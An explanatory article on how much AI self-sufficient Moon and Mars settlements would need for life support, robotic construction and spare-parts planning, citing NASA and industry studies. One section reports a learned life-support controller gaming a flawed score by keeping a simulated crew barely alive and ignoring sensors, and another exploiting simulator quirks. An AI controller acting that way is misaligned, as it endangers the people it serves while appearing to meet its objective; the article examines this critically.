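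Jones attributes the slow progress in automation to a lack of practice. Carmakers have built about a billion vehicles and redesigned them for decades, whereas NASA has had one operating life-support system of this kind, in a place hard to reach. He expects life support to benefit from general progress in AI without needing much research of its own. Jones is not a neutral historian, because he and a colleague argued in a 2003 paper that simple controllers were adequate and that advanced ones added complexity without a clear gain in reliability.

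The station's record only partly supports him. People have lived there since 2000 with simple controllers on each machine, but *A Methodology for Resilience-based Design* (Rines, 2023) points out that engineers at mission control decide the level at which each machine runs. People on Earth have therefore always provided a kind of supervisory control. A settlement could do without computerized supervisory control if its own residents did that work.

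Software has also controlled air and water systems in tests on the ground. In one NASA test, four people lived in a closed habitat for 91 days while wheat in a separate chamber helped to recycle their air. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001) report in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* that their software moved gases between the chambers, managed an incinerator, and ran for 73 days in a row with little human help. A later version ran a water-recovery system around the clock for 16 months. Both versions used procedures written by people, so neither needed advanced AI.

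Kortenkamp and colleagues found that programmers had to do a lot of recoding after even small changes to the life-support equipment or its goals. To recalibrate a sensor, someone had to stop the software, change its settings by hand and restart it. A settlement would keep needing such changes as filters clog, pumps age and crops grow.

### Teaching a controller to run life support

Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore tried programs that could learn. They built a simplified simulation of four people with machines for air, water and food, and ran it in steps of about an hour. They first tried Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The results were erratic, and its best attempt kept the mission going for 38 hours, compared with 56 hours for a simple rule of using up the stores first.

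A genetic algorithm, which tests many candidate plans, keeps the best and combines or randomly alters them, did far better. Its best plan repeated a fixed sequence of actions and kept the simulated mission going for about 700 hours, or 29 days. It did so by letting the crew's air and water fall to very low levels before topping them up from storage. The mission ended only if clean air stayed below a quarter of a unit per person for more than three hours, so a plan could leave the crew short of air and still earn a high score. The plan also checked no sensors, so it would not have reacted to a broken pump.

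The algorithms are old, but a more capable learner given the same flawed score would also be rewarded for keeping people barely alive, and might do it more efficiently. The developers could have fixed this small alignment problem by penalising every hour of thin air, but only because they had looked at how the plan worked.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems* (2004) tested a learned controller in BioSim, a fuller simulation with crops, an incinerator and power. According to Jones, it outperformed an expert-designed controller, partly by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation, where a small change in one quantity has a disproportionate effect on another. A real habitat may also have such effects, but they may differ from those in the simulator.

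Newer algorithms have not removed this difficulty. Rines compared four, and the best, soft actor-critic, kept learning after deployment to adapt to faults it had not seen in training. It was also tested in a more complex simulated habitat, where it read eight quantities and controlled six actions. There it learned to handle normal operation, which hand-written software could already do, but struggled with unexpected events, which were the reason the researchers wanted a system that learns.

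Training in simulation can work in orbit when engineers understand the physics well. On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to steer Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which the team believes was the first such flight in space. During training, the team varied the simulated robot's mass and destination so that the controller would cope with differences in the real robot. An air system is harder to simulate because it includes people, microbes and worn parts, and its operators cannot simply switch it off and try again.

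Diagnosis is a safer use for machine learning, because people can check the answer before acting on it. Eshima, Nabity and colleagues (2022) ran air rich in carbon dioxide through a real bed of absorbent material, introduced a leak and trained a model to estimate its severity (*A Diagnostics Model for Detecting Leak Severity*). Members of the same group have since published a method for responding to such faults, *A generative machine learning framework for anomaly response in cyclical processes* (2026). Sensors can fail as well, and *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Sensor Networks for Extraterrestrial Habitats* describes a neural network, tested in a habitat simulator, for detecting false temperature and pressure readings. A settlement would need something like this before relying on any automatic controller, because a controller that works correctly will still overheat a room if its thermometer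 reads too low.

### When the loop is alive

A self-sufficient settlement would also have to grow food, which is the part of life support whose control is least understood. Crops take in carbon dioxide and release oxygen only as fast as they grow. *A Qualitative Analysis of Gas Exchange in Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* (1982) reports wide swings in the atmosphere of sealed systems that combine plants with organisms that feed on them or their products.

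Jones calculates that the air in two station modules contains enough oxygen to last a small crew about 20 days, but only enough carbon dioxide to last their crops about 40 minutes. The crop figure assumes that the crew's breath supplies half the carbon dioxide the plants need. The other half has to come from burning or composting the inedible parts of earlier crops.

Jones simulated what happens when the incinerator in such a system breaks. In his very simple model, all the plants have a 60-day growing season, half of each harvest is edible, and tanks hold ten days' supply of oxygen and carbon dioxide. While the incinerator is out of action, the plants live on stored carbon dioxide and keep making oxygen, but the oxygen tank is already full, so the surplus is lost. After the repair, the controller burns waste as fast as it can to refill the carbon dioxide tank. This uses up oxygen that the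 crew will need after the harvest, when the new seedlings produce very little. The system can tolerate a breakdown of up to 11 days. After a longer one, the crew would have to live on the oxygen in the cabin air.

If the controller stops burning waste whenever stored oxygen falls below twice the amount needed for the next planting, the system can survive repeated 14-day breakdowns, or a single 21-day breakdown, without extra equipment. Adding stored food as well lets it survive one 60-day breakdown and increases mass by about 10 percent. An engineer found these improvements with an ordinary simulation, and a very simple controller could apply them. It was harder to notice that a repaired incinerator could cause an oxygen shortage weeks later.

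Real crops would be less predictable than Jones's. *Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (2024) looked for faults in sensor data from EDEN ISS, a project on growing food for space missions. Nobody had clearly defined an unhealthy state of the system, and there were no records of confirmed faults to learn from, so the researchers used methods that flag unusual patterns and group them. But an unusual pattern may be harmless, and a slow decline can look normal for weeks. Space Settlement Progress' *Stability and limitations of environmental control and life support systems* describes a thesis by Curt Holmer that looked for early warnings of collapse. He linked a system's stability to how completely it recycled and how complex its ecosystem was, and checked his model against NASA's closed-habitat tests.

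Work on automated greenhouses on Earth is somewhat encouraging. A team from the University of California, Davis came second of 46 in an international contest for automated greenhouses, and its members describe the lessons in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (Liu, Choi and Liu, 2025). *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) used learned controllers and a language model to control the temperature in a real greenhouse about half a metre wide, with a live plant inside. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) simulated winter lettuce and trained a controller to limit how far, and for how long in total, the climate left a safe range.

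These controllers can ventilate with outside air, whereas a sealed farm in a settlement would have to process all the gas it contains. Limiting the total of all violations also suits lettuce better than people, who could die in one hour of unsafe air even if the total for the year were low.

*ARIA* would use a language model as an adviser instead. Its designers imagine a Martian habitat in which the carbon dioxide remover is failing just as an algae tank turns too acidic, while the crew cannot reach Earth. Several programs would monitor different parts of the system, and the language model would rank possible responses for the crew but could not operate any equipment. The designers project that with the adviser, carbon dioxide would peak at 6.4 millimetres of mercury, below the threshold for impaired thinking, and the algae would survive. Without it, the algae would die. Because the designers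 wrote both outcomes, the scenario shows how the system is meant to work but is not evidence that it does.

### Which jobs need AI

People have done a lot of life-support work by hand. On the Russian space station Mir, crew members spent three or four hours a day collecting floating water in bags. In a larger settlement, residents could take shifts setting each machine's targets, comparing readings and deciding when to run the incinerator. If the carbon dioxide removal system failed, they could use disposable lithium hydroxide canisters and a portable fan until they repaired it or ran out of canisters.

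Sealing off a large leak and shutting down a contaminated oxygen generator must be automated because they have to happen quickly. Constant small adjustments to temperature, flow and pressure are also better left to machines, because people get bored and tired. Thermostats, PID controllers and fixed safety rules can do all of this. Automating supervisory control would save labour, and hand-written software has done it for months at a time in ground tests.

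Unfamiliar faults are still the best reason to use advanced AI, especially faults that have spread through several machines or through a farm whose conditions are drifting. But AI could advise people instead of controlling the equipment, if stores of air, water and food lasted long enough for people to consider its advice. Jones notes that more complete recycling and smaller stores would require more capable automation. A self-sufficient settlement needs that recycling, but it can choose how much to keep in reserve.

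## Building with robots before and after people arrive

Stored air and water are useful only inside a sealed building with a power supply, and nobody has built one on the Moon or Mars. Settlers who arrived before it was ready would have to live in their spacecraft and use up its supplies while they worked. Since the 1990s, mission planners have therefore proposed sending the equipment years ahead. *Mars Seed* (Stork, Greene and colleagues, 2026) explains that making fuel and oxygen on Mars reduces the mass to launch from Earth, and that the crew can stay on Earth until the resources they need are secure.

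The demands of outdoor work are another reason to send machines first. According to NASA's *Moon to Mars Architecture Update* (2025), at least two astronauts must go outside together, so that one can help if the other is injured or a suit fails. The agency plans to land four to six people on its first Mars missions, so a single outdoor job could occupy half the crew. Jaret Matthews, who runs the rover company Astrolab, says human labour in lunar factories would be "prohibitively expensive and dangerous" (Gerut, *'Pure insanity'*, 2026). Matthews has a commercial interest in this view, but NASA's two-person rule is also evidence of the danger.

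### From bare ground to a sealed habitat

Mars Seed, a design by the California research institute Pioneer Labs, sets out the order of work in unusual detail. A 20-tonne cargo of machines would turn Martian air, ice and soil into plastic and build habitats with it. Nobody has built the system, but on paper it would produce 870 square metres of pressurised floor in a little over four years, enough for about two dozen people.

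The cargo would have to land on flat ground with ice close to the surface, probably near 50 degrees latitude. Finding such a place requires a survey. NASA still lacks similar information about the Moon's south pole, including detailed elevation maps, the mechanical properties of the soil and the location of ice. A survey rover needs little onboard intelligence because it can stop and wait for instructions whenever its next step is unclear.

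The next task is to supply electricity. Mars Seed relies on a six-tonne, 40-kilowatt nuclear reactor, which its designers expect robots to set up in 30 to 40 days. The mass budget covers only two mobile robots, each a 500-kilogram rover that can carry up to 1,600 kilograms, so neither could carry the reactor in one piece. The rovers would also have to connect cables and pipes, and until the reactor started they would have only the power they had brought. They would do this job only once, so they could not improve with practice, and a bad mistake could end the mission.

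Digging is more repetitive. The rovers would move about four tonnes of soil a day and put 3.2 tonnes of it on top of the habitats as a radiation shield. Most of the rest would go into a tank of water to release nutrients for microbes. A test on Earth suggests the digging rate is achievable. Equipment World's *Construction on the Moon?* (2026) describes a prototype excavator, attached to an Astrolab rover, that dug about 94 kilograms of sand every three and a half minutes. At that rate it could dig a day's supply for Mars Seed in two and a half hours. But a person drove the rover, a second vehicle hauled the sand away, and the machine did not have to work for four years in abrasive dust.

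The resource plants then have to start, because Mars Seed makes its walls from what they produce. A mission that brought its habitat from Earth could install it earlier. Waste heat from the reactor would melt underground ice, a method that crews in Antarctica have used for decades. One electrical device would split carbon dioxide from the air into oxygen and carbon monoxide, and another would turn the carbon monoxide into acetic acid, which the microbes eat. MOXIE, an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover, has already made oxygen this way on Mars, at 12 grams an hour. Mars Seed would need about 60 times that rate from the same step. Together, its two devices would produce a surplus of 24 kilograms of oxygen a day, enough for 28 people.

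Four tanks would grow the microbes for 29 hours at a time, then take 19 hours to empty and refill. Simple controllers could run this cycle by adding acid when the liquid became too alkaline and circulating cold water when it became too warm. Repairs are more demanding. The designers expect the membranes in the acid-making equipment to wear out and want robots to replace them without help.

A large printer would mix the dried microbes with soil, heat the mixture to 180 °C and build a corrugated arch 5 metres wide and 15 metres long. In the closest precedent that Stork and colleagues cite, a 180-kilogram printer made a structure about a metre across. Their printer would be roughly ten times heavier and cover a hundred times the space. Another machine would purify some of the plastic and make an airtight liner, and the rovers would bury the arch under 400 tonnes of soil. The printer can follow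 a prepared file, but a person or an automated system would have to detect any bad layers. The rovers would also have to pile up the soil in a safe order. The designers' strength calculation does not yet cover the end walls or how the soil and the arch push on each other.

The habitat needs a leak test before anyone moves in. If it held air at 57 kilopascals, the pressure Mars Seed assumes, and leaked 0.1 percent a day, the pressure would fall by 57 pascals a day. Cooling the air by one degree from 290 kelvin would lower the pressure by another 57,000 / 290 = 197 pascals, more than three days' leakage. The test therefore has to record temperature as well as pressure for a week or more, which any data logger can do. Finding the hole is much harder because a robot would have to search 230 square metres of liner and every fitting around the airlock and valves, and the design does not yet include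 those fittings.

### What a delay does to remote control

People on Earth could do many of these jobs by steering the machines. The operator sends a command, waits to see what happened and sends a correction. If each correction depends on the result of the previous one, the time spent waiting is

T = n × d

where n is the number of corrections and d is the round-trip delay. The table compares a task that needs 200 corrections with the same task done by a robot that makes 19 out of every 20 corrections itself.

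| Place | Round trip | Waiting for 200 corrections | Waiting for 10 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, as in Apollo | 3 seconds | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Moon, slowest Artemis link | 14 seconds | 47 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Mars at its closest | 8 minutes | 27 hours | 80 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 44 minutes | 6 days | 7 hours |

If a base needed a thousand such tasks done one after another, operators would spend about 32 days waiting on the slowest lunar link, and between 3 and 17 years for Mars. Running several machines at once would shorten this, as would sending commands in batches when operators were confident of the result. But even a robot that makes most of its own corrections would be slower on Mars than a fully remote-controlled one on the Moon. To match the Moon's 47 minutes when Mars is farthest away, a robot could get help from operators only once per task.

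The formula also holds only if the machine can stop safely while it waits. A rover with a full load usually can. A printer that stops halfway through a layer of hot plastic may leave a weak seam, so it has to respond to problems itself even on the Moon.

People on Earth can therefore build a lunar settlement remotely, while a settlement on Mars needs either local labour or local AI.

### The Moon: remote control first

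NASA's current plans for its Moon Base, near the lunar south pole, take advantage of the short signal delay. Astrolab and Lunar Outpost are building buggies for astronauts to drive, due on the Moon by 2028. Origo's *Rejtélyes küldetésre indulnak a NASA holdjárói* (2026), a Hungarian report on a NASA update, says that operators will drive them remotely before the astronauts arrive, to map up to six kilometres of ground a day. VIPER, a rover that will look for ice in permanently dark craters, is fully built and due to go in 2027.

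The early missions will do little construction. ABC News (2026) reports that the base's first phase, which runs through 2029, includes 25 launches and 21 landings but only about four tonnes of cargo. That averages about 190 kilograms per landing, and the total is about what Mars Seed's rovers would have to move in a day. The agency intends to build permanent infrastructure in the second phase and permanent living quarters in the third. Astronomy gives 2032 as the target for a permanent base and calls the timeline tight.

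NASA wants its machines to become more independent. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) describes a planned test in which three small rovers will decide among themselves how to explore a patch of ground. In 2025 the agency added a utility rover to its plans, with a robotic arm and the capacity to move several tonnes. Astronauts nearby or operators on Earth will be able to drive it, and it will have semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes. But that same year, NASA added the autonomous assembly and construction of lunar structures to its list of technologies it needs but does not have.

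In a webcast for investors on 4 August 2026, SpaceX (2026) announced a much larger plan to land a lot of cargo on the Moon and build factories there. "The robots will be helpful with that," Musk said. The factories would mine lunar soil for aluminium, titanium and silicon and make satellites for AI computing, using chips from Earth. They would not necessarily help anyone live on the Moon, though the company also presents its lunar base as a test of how to sustain people beyond Earth.

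Musk gave no details about the robots. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, an article on Space.com, presumes that he means Optimus, a humanoid robot made by his car company, Tesla. Teslarati's *Tesla isn't joking about building Optimus at an industrial scale* (2026) reports that Tesla is setting up a production line in California intended to make a million a year. This target does not show that the robot can connect a coolant pipe in a vacuum and lunar dust. The robot would also need to decide what to do if the pipe did not fit, and a humanoid body does not solve that problem.

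Starship, the rocket that would carry the cargo, has to be ready first. It was still making test flights in August, and SpaceX had yet to show that it could transfer fuel between ships in orbit. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said that an uncrewed cargo flight to the Moon would follow next year's Artemis mission and that people would land in 2028. In February, SpaceX had been aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by Aletihad. By October the target was the end of 2027, according to the Russian-language report *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026).

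Remote control from Earth would help a lunar settlement grow, but it would also make the settlement a poor backup against a catastrophe on Earth. If the catastrophe killed the operators, the settlement would lose most of its construction workers. Residents could take over the controls, as NASA's utility rover would allow, if enough of them knew how to use the machines and had time to spare.

### Mars: local labour or local AI

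Settlers on Mars could also steer robots from inside a habitat, or from a ship in orbit, with almost no delay. This would avoid most of the danger of working outdoors and much of the need for AI. But steering robots from nearby cannot prepare the base before the settlers arrive unless an earlier crew lives in a ready-made habitat and does the work. Stork and colleagues say that either such a crew or "sufficiently capable robotics" could set up their equipment, and they prefer robots.

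Mars Seed lists the level of robotics needed to assemble and operate the system as an open question, and it does not estimate the control and communication systems in detail. It is therefore good evidence about how much mass and power a robot-built base might need, but it offers almost no evidence about whether robots could build one.

The designers also compared Mars Seed with a simpler mission of the same mass, which would bring 13.5 tonnes of plastic from Earth and mix it with Martian soil. The simpler mission could build 810 square metres, perhaps much faster, before running out of plastic. Mars Seed would take nearly four years to catch up but could reach 2,100 square metres after ten years if its equipment lasted. The simpler mission has no ice well, microbe tanks or acid-making equipment, so its robots would mostly dig, print and install liners. Making the plastic on Mars would let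 the settlement rely less on Earth, but it would have to rely more on machines that work unattended.

A smaller base would not help much. Pioneer Labs also describes a six-person version with less than half the mass, but it needs all the same processes, so its robots would have less soil to move but would still have to deal with nearly as many kinds of fault.

SpaceX is further from building a city on Mars than one on the Moon. As recently as 2025, Musk aimed to send an uncrewed mission to Mars by the end of 2026. In February 2026 he wrote that a self-growing city on Mars would take more than 20 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026).

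### Scripts and surprises

A machine can follow a script if its designers know what it will encounter and it can safely stop when something is wrong. Hauling soil along a cleared route, printing identical arches and running microbe tanks all nearly meet these conditions. These tasks need good sensors and reliable parts, and perhaps some machine learning to recognise rocks or badly printed layers, but not advanced AI.

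Unloading and connecting the equipment is less predictable, because the ground may be uneven, a latch may jam or dust may get into a connector. Engineers can prevent some of these problems by testing complete modules on Earth, using connectors that tolerate poor alignment, or leaving the reactor on its lander and unrolling a cable. Each of these choices leaves the robot with fewer decisions to make but usually adds mass.

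Repairs are the hardest tasks to program in advance because damage can take many forms. A robot can replace a standard filter with the same movements each time, but if it finds a torn liner behind a fallen strap, it has to work out what happened, what it can safely move and which repair will hold. If nobody is there and advice from Earth is slow to arrive, that comes close to requiring advanced AI. In 2019, NASA chose a group led by Purdue University to run an institute on habitats that can recover from damage, partly with the help of autonomous robots.

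The number of unforeseen problems matters as much as their difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Mars Seed's 13 subsystems has one a month. The robots would then face 650 in the 50 months before the crew arrives. Engineers on Earth could study each problem and send instructions, as they do for rovers today, and the delay would not endanger anyone because no crew would be there yet. However, a problem that stopped the robots from moving could still end the project.

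After people arrive, they can free a stuck rover or hold a part in place, but they also need much more building. Housing 500 people at 35 square metres each takes 17,500 square metres. One Mars Seed system builds about 220 a year, so it would take 80 years. Eight systems could finish in ten. At the same rate of one problem each per month, their 104 subsystems would have three or four problems a day. A few dozen settlers could probably deal with those, working mostly from indoors, if the machines handled the routine work.

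## Spare parts, repair and supply

Most repairs use up a part, and a settlement on Mars could not quickly get another one from Earth. Earth orbits the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth overtakes Mars every 1 / (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days, or about 26 months. A cargo ship needs far less fuel if it leaves at the right point in this cycle, so there is one launch window per cycle. The flight then takes 200 to 250 days, according to *How Do Lessons Learned on the International Space Station (ISS) Help Plan* (Jones, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016). If a pump fails just after the last ship in a launch window has left Earth, its replacement may take almost three years to arrive.

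Somebody therefore has to forecast what will break. On the International Space Station a bad forecast is a nuisance, because cargo can reach the crew within a day or two of launch. In 2013 a valve in one of the station's carbon dioxide removers kept failing to change position, and the crew's only spares were worn from earlier use. NASASpaceflight's *ISS hardware issues providing lessons to be learned for BEO missions* (2013) reports that engineers on the ground were repairing more valves to send up the following year. Meanwhile the crew could clean the old valves or switch to the station's other remover. Mars crews will probably have to go 3.8 to 6.5 times longer without resupply than anyone has so far, according to *Modeling Logistics and Supportability for Crewed Missions Beyond Low Earth Orbit* (Vega, Kulikowski and colleagues, 2024).

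### How many spares are enough

Planners usually assume that a working part is as likely to fail on one day as on any other, whatever its age. The number of failures then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random events that happen at a steady average rate. The expected number of failures is

m = n × t / MTBF

where n is the number of identical units in use, t is the time until the next delivery and MTBF is one unit's mean time between failures. The chance that k spares suffice is the chance of k failures or fewer, which is the sum of the first k + 1 terms of the distribution:

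P = e<sup>−m</sup> × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m<sup>k</sup>/k!)

For a pump with an MTBF of 30 months, the expected number of failures over the 26 months until the next delivery is m = 26/30 = 0.87. With no spare, the chance of having a working pump for the whole period is 42 percent. One spare raises it to 78 percent, and four raise it to 99.8 percent.

A settlement has many vital parts, and a shortage of any one can stop a machine. *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability* (Owens and de Weck, 2018) therefore multiplies the chances of having enough of each part. The table shows the result for a hundred different parts, each as reliable as the pump.

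| Spares of each part | Chance that one part is covered | Chance that all hundred are covered | Total spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | Almost nil | 100 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.3% | 200 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 30% | 300 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 82% | 400 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 97% | 500 |
| 6 | 99.997% | 99.7% | 600 |

To be 99 percent sure of having enough spares for all hundred parts, planners have to be 99.99 percent sure of having enough for each one. That takes six spares of each part, or 600 in total. On average, there would be only 87 failures before the next ship arrived, so most of the spares would still be unused.

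If that ship never came, the same stock would have to last 52 months, and the chance of covering every part would fall from 99.7 to 81 percent. If no ship ever came again, there would be a 50 percent chance that within about five and a half years at least one of the hundred parts would fail with no spare left, while hundreds of spares for other parts were still in storage. The hundred parts would fail about 40 times a year in total, so 600 spares would last 15 years only if the failures were spread evenly across the parts.

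Recycling increases the number of parts that need spares. Lange and Anderson's *Reliability Impacts in Life Support Architecture and Technology Selection* compared designs for four people on a one-year mission in deep space. Without backups or spares, a design that relied on stored water and oxygen had a 20 percent chance of lasting the year. The design with the most recycling, which had 90 types of component that needed spares, had a 0.6 percent chance. When Lange and Anderson added enough spares to make each design 99.9 percent reliable, the lightest one recycled its water but brought its oxygen from Earth. A self-sufficient settlement cannot import oxygen, so it has to maintain the extra recycling machinery.

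### What experience did to the forecasts

The accuracy of these calculations depends on the accuracy of the failure rates used in them. Owens and de Weck compared the failure rates that engineers had estimated before use with the 2018 estimates for 50 replaceable units in the station's life support. Half of the estimates had fallen with experience and 18 percent had risen. The other 32 percent had not changed, usually because the unit had not yet failed or run for long enough to justify an update.

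To have a 99.5 percent chance of carrying enough spares for a 1,200-day mission, the crew would need 14.3 tonnes of them by the old estimates and 9.7 tonnes by the revised ones. The equipment itself weighs less than 1.4 tonnes, so even the lower figure is about seven times its mass.

Underestimating failure rates was more dangerous than overestimating them. The pump that moves urine into the station's distiller failed nine times in its first decade, and its estimated failure rate rose to 7.8 times the original figure. The estimated rate for the selector valves in the carbon dioxide remover, the kind that ran short in 2013, more than quadrupled. Owens and de Weck calculate that a crew who had packed spares using the old estimates would have had an almost 7 percent risk of running out of some part, rather than the 0.5 percent they expected. If the true failure rate of the pump in the worked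 example were 7.8 times the assumed rate, six spares would last until the next delivery only about half the time.

Testing corrects errors in failure-rate estimates slowly. *More Data Needed for Failure Rate Estimation, Validation, and Uncertainty Reduction* (Owens, Piontek and colleagues, 2020) simulated a ten-year test in which a part with a mean time between failures of two and a half years failed four times. Engineers who initially believed the part was five times as reliable as it was, and updated that belief by the station's usual method, would still have underestimated its failure rate by 44 percent at the end. Running many copies at once would be faster. A large settlement would do this anyway with common parts, so its forecasts for them should become quite good, but rare parts would remain a problem.

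### The Mars One assessment

Mars One was a private project, announced in 2012, to send four settlers on a one-way trip to Mars and four more at each launch window after that. It never launched anyone, but it prompted the best-known study of what a growing settlement would need from Earth, *An Independent Assessment of the Technical Feasibility of the Mars One Mission Plan* (Do, Ho and colleagues, 2014), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study calculated the spares needed for life support, for equipment that extracts water and gases on Mars, and for spacesuit batteries. It required a 99 percent chance that the stock would last 26 months and divided that target evenly among the parts.

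The first four settlers would need about 13.5 tonnes of spares if they grew all their food, or 10.4 tonnes if they ate stored food. Most of the difference would come from the crop lighting and a machine to remove the surplus oxygen the plants produce. The study assumed each lander could carry 2.5 tonnes, so the larger stock would require six landers.

Spares would also take up a growing share of the cargo. Each new crew would bring about the same amount of new equipment, but the spares would have to cover everything already on Mars as well as the new equipment. After 130 months, spares would make up 62 percent of the mass brought from Earth.

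Some of the assumptions favored Mars One. Do and colleagues assumed that every repair would succeed and that storage tanks would never fail. Where they had no data or similar equipment to go by, they used a mean time between failures of 500,000 hours, or 57 years, which they called optimistic. They also left out power and communications. But Owens and de Weck, who also worked on the MIT study, later found that experience on the station had cut the spares needed for a long mission by roughly a third. The exact tonnage is therefore uncertain, but a settlement that expands by importing machines will need to import more spares as it expands, unless it learns to make them.

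### Failures that spares cannot cure

The Poisson formula treats failures as independent, but one fault can disable several identical units. This is called a *common-cause failure*, and spares of the same design cannot fix it. Examples include a seal material that dissolves in the fluid it is meant to contain and a wrong instruction in every copy of a maintenance manual.

Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe as the de facto standard because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. Suppose each of n identical units has a probability p of failing, and a fraction β of failures have a common cause that disables them all. The chance that every unit fails is about

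βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>n</sup>

Let p be 1 percent. If failures were independent, three units would all fail one time in a million. With β = 10 percent, the common-cause term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the independent term is 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. The chance of losing all three is therefore about one in a thousand. With only two units, the chance of losing both is about one in 925, and adding a fourth or even a tenth unit would barely reduce the risk below one in a thousand.

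*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025) gives 10% as a typical value for β. Harry Jones, the NASA engineer who modelled the broken incinerator, recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and keeping units apart so that they do not share power, controls or location. In the example, all four units would fail once in a thousand times if they were identical, but less than once in 800,000 times if they were split into two pairs that had nothing in common with each other.

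Using different designs is expensive, however. Jones, Hodgson and colleagues point out that each design needs its own development project, spares, procedures and training. A small settlement would have to divide its stock and its specialists among the designs.

Keeping spares on a shelf helps with some common-cause failures. In *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, Jones distinguishes single events, such as a power surge, from flaws that make identical units fail in the same way. Stored spares survive a surge that destroys every running unit, but they share any design flaw, so each replacement may fail as the original did.

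### When the design has to change

In *We Can't Count on Repairing All Failures Going to Mars*, Jones (2016) thinks that design flaws are the main weakness in plans to take enough spares to Mars. He accepts that spares can keep a machine running if engineers have built, broken and redesigned it for generations, but new space equipment has no such history. Mistakes in its requirements, design or materials tend to appear early and cause the same failure repeatedly. Based on the record of the International Space Station's life support, he expects such failures on the way to Mars and thinks they will probably require design changes.

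The urine processor on the International Space Station had a problem that a new pump would not have solved. The crew treated urine with a formula containing sulphuric acid to stop microbes from growing. Astronauts' urine turned out to contain more calcium in orbit than on the ground, and solid calcium sulphate formed in the treated urine. *Status of ISS Water Management and Recovery* (2022) reports that the American side switched to phosphoric acid to deal with the deposits. Somebody on Earth had to choose the new chemical, make it and send it up.

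The wider record also supports Jones. Over one 865-day period, the station's life support needed 22 times as much maintenance as the design estimate. Jones and colleagues say that ground support and resupply made the solutions possible, and that some of the problems would have threatened a Mars crew's survival. But they also report that several systems ran almost flawlessly for 15 years, and that the oxygen generator worked well after a bad start. A settlement that used its machines for decades while Earth could still help would discover many of their flaws before it had to manage alone. It would be in much more danger if it lost Earth's help soon after installing something new.

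Settlers would have one advantage over engineers on Earth, because they could examine broken parts directly. NASA learned a great deal from failed station hardware that the space shuttle brought home. Russian engineers had no way to bring theirs back, so they knew less about how to improve it. But a settlement would need laboratories and people or machines able to work out why a part had failed.

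### Repairing smaller pieces

The station's crew normally replace a whole box when one component fails. This is quick, but it throws away all the working components in the box. Repairing circuit boards, valves and motors would make the stock of spares last much longer. NASA studied the idea for electronics from 2006 to 2009. Using a cost model for ten years of station operations, it estimated that replacing circuit boards instead of whole boxes would cut costs by 82 percent but increase crew time for repairs by 28 percent. Replacing individual components on the boards would save only another 2 percent. In an experiment in orbit, astronauts with one hour of hands-on training soldered some components successfully but failed at other tasks.

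Jones (2020), in *Lower Level Repair Can Easily Fail Due to High Complexity*, argues against lower-level repair. He says that broken components typically cause only about 20 percent of system failures, and the rest come from errors in areas such as design, software, manufacturing and procedures. NASA's electronics study was more favourable, but still found that component-level repair could have handled only 42 percent of the station's electrical problems.

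His other objection is that finding the fault can take much longer than fixing it. He relies on data that the engineer Joseph Wohl collected from thousands of repairs to electronic equipment in the 1960s. In a typical set of field repairs, technicians finished 54 percent within an hour and 92 percent within ten hours, but some of the rest took tens of hours. When experimenters deliberately introduced faults in a laboratory, the long delays disappeared, presumably because people can quickly diagnose the faults they can imagine.

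Wohl's model of these repairs assumes that each successive test takes longer than the last, by about 15 percent on average. It measures complexity by how many other components a typical component connects to directly. Above about 7.5 connections, the predicted average repair time becomes infinite, which in practice means that technicians never solve some problems. The exact threshold is unreliable because it comes from a curve fitted to a few old data sets. But Wohl attributed it to the number of things a person can keep in mind at once, a limit that may not apply to an AI.

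Jones would rather send complete boxes as spares, because launches have become ten to twenty times cheaper and mass matters less than safety. This is sensible advice for an expedition, but a settlement cut off from Earth will run out of boxes. Its people would have to repair components and eventually make them.

### Making parts on Mars

Local manufacturing would solve much of the forecasting problem, because settlers could wait until something broke before deciding what to make. If the hundred parts in the earlier example had equal mass and one machine could make any of them from the same raw material, material for about 110 parts would give a 99 percent chance of lasting 26 months. Achieving the same chance with finished spares would take 600 of them. Vega and colleagues include this kind of pooling in NASA's planning model and note that recycling broken parts would let a crew reuse the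 material.

A printer that makes plastic brackets cannot make a pump bearing, a gas sensor or a computer chip. The station has more than 5,700 replaceable units. Nearly 200 manufacturers supply these units and the parts inside them, and those companies buy metals, chemicals, tools and electronics from others. A settlement could simplify its designs and use the same few motors and valves everywhere, but a flaw in one of them could then do more damage. It could also stockpile chips, which are light, and concentrate on making heavy or simple things. The stockpile might last decades, but a settlement that hopes to survive indefinitely needs a way to replace its chips or live without them.

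Very little of the inventory planning needs AI. Lange and Anderson used a spreadsheet, and Owens and de Weck used standard optimisation methods to find the lightest stock that would be adequate. Ordinary software can also record what is on each shelf and warn when supplies run low.

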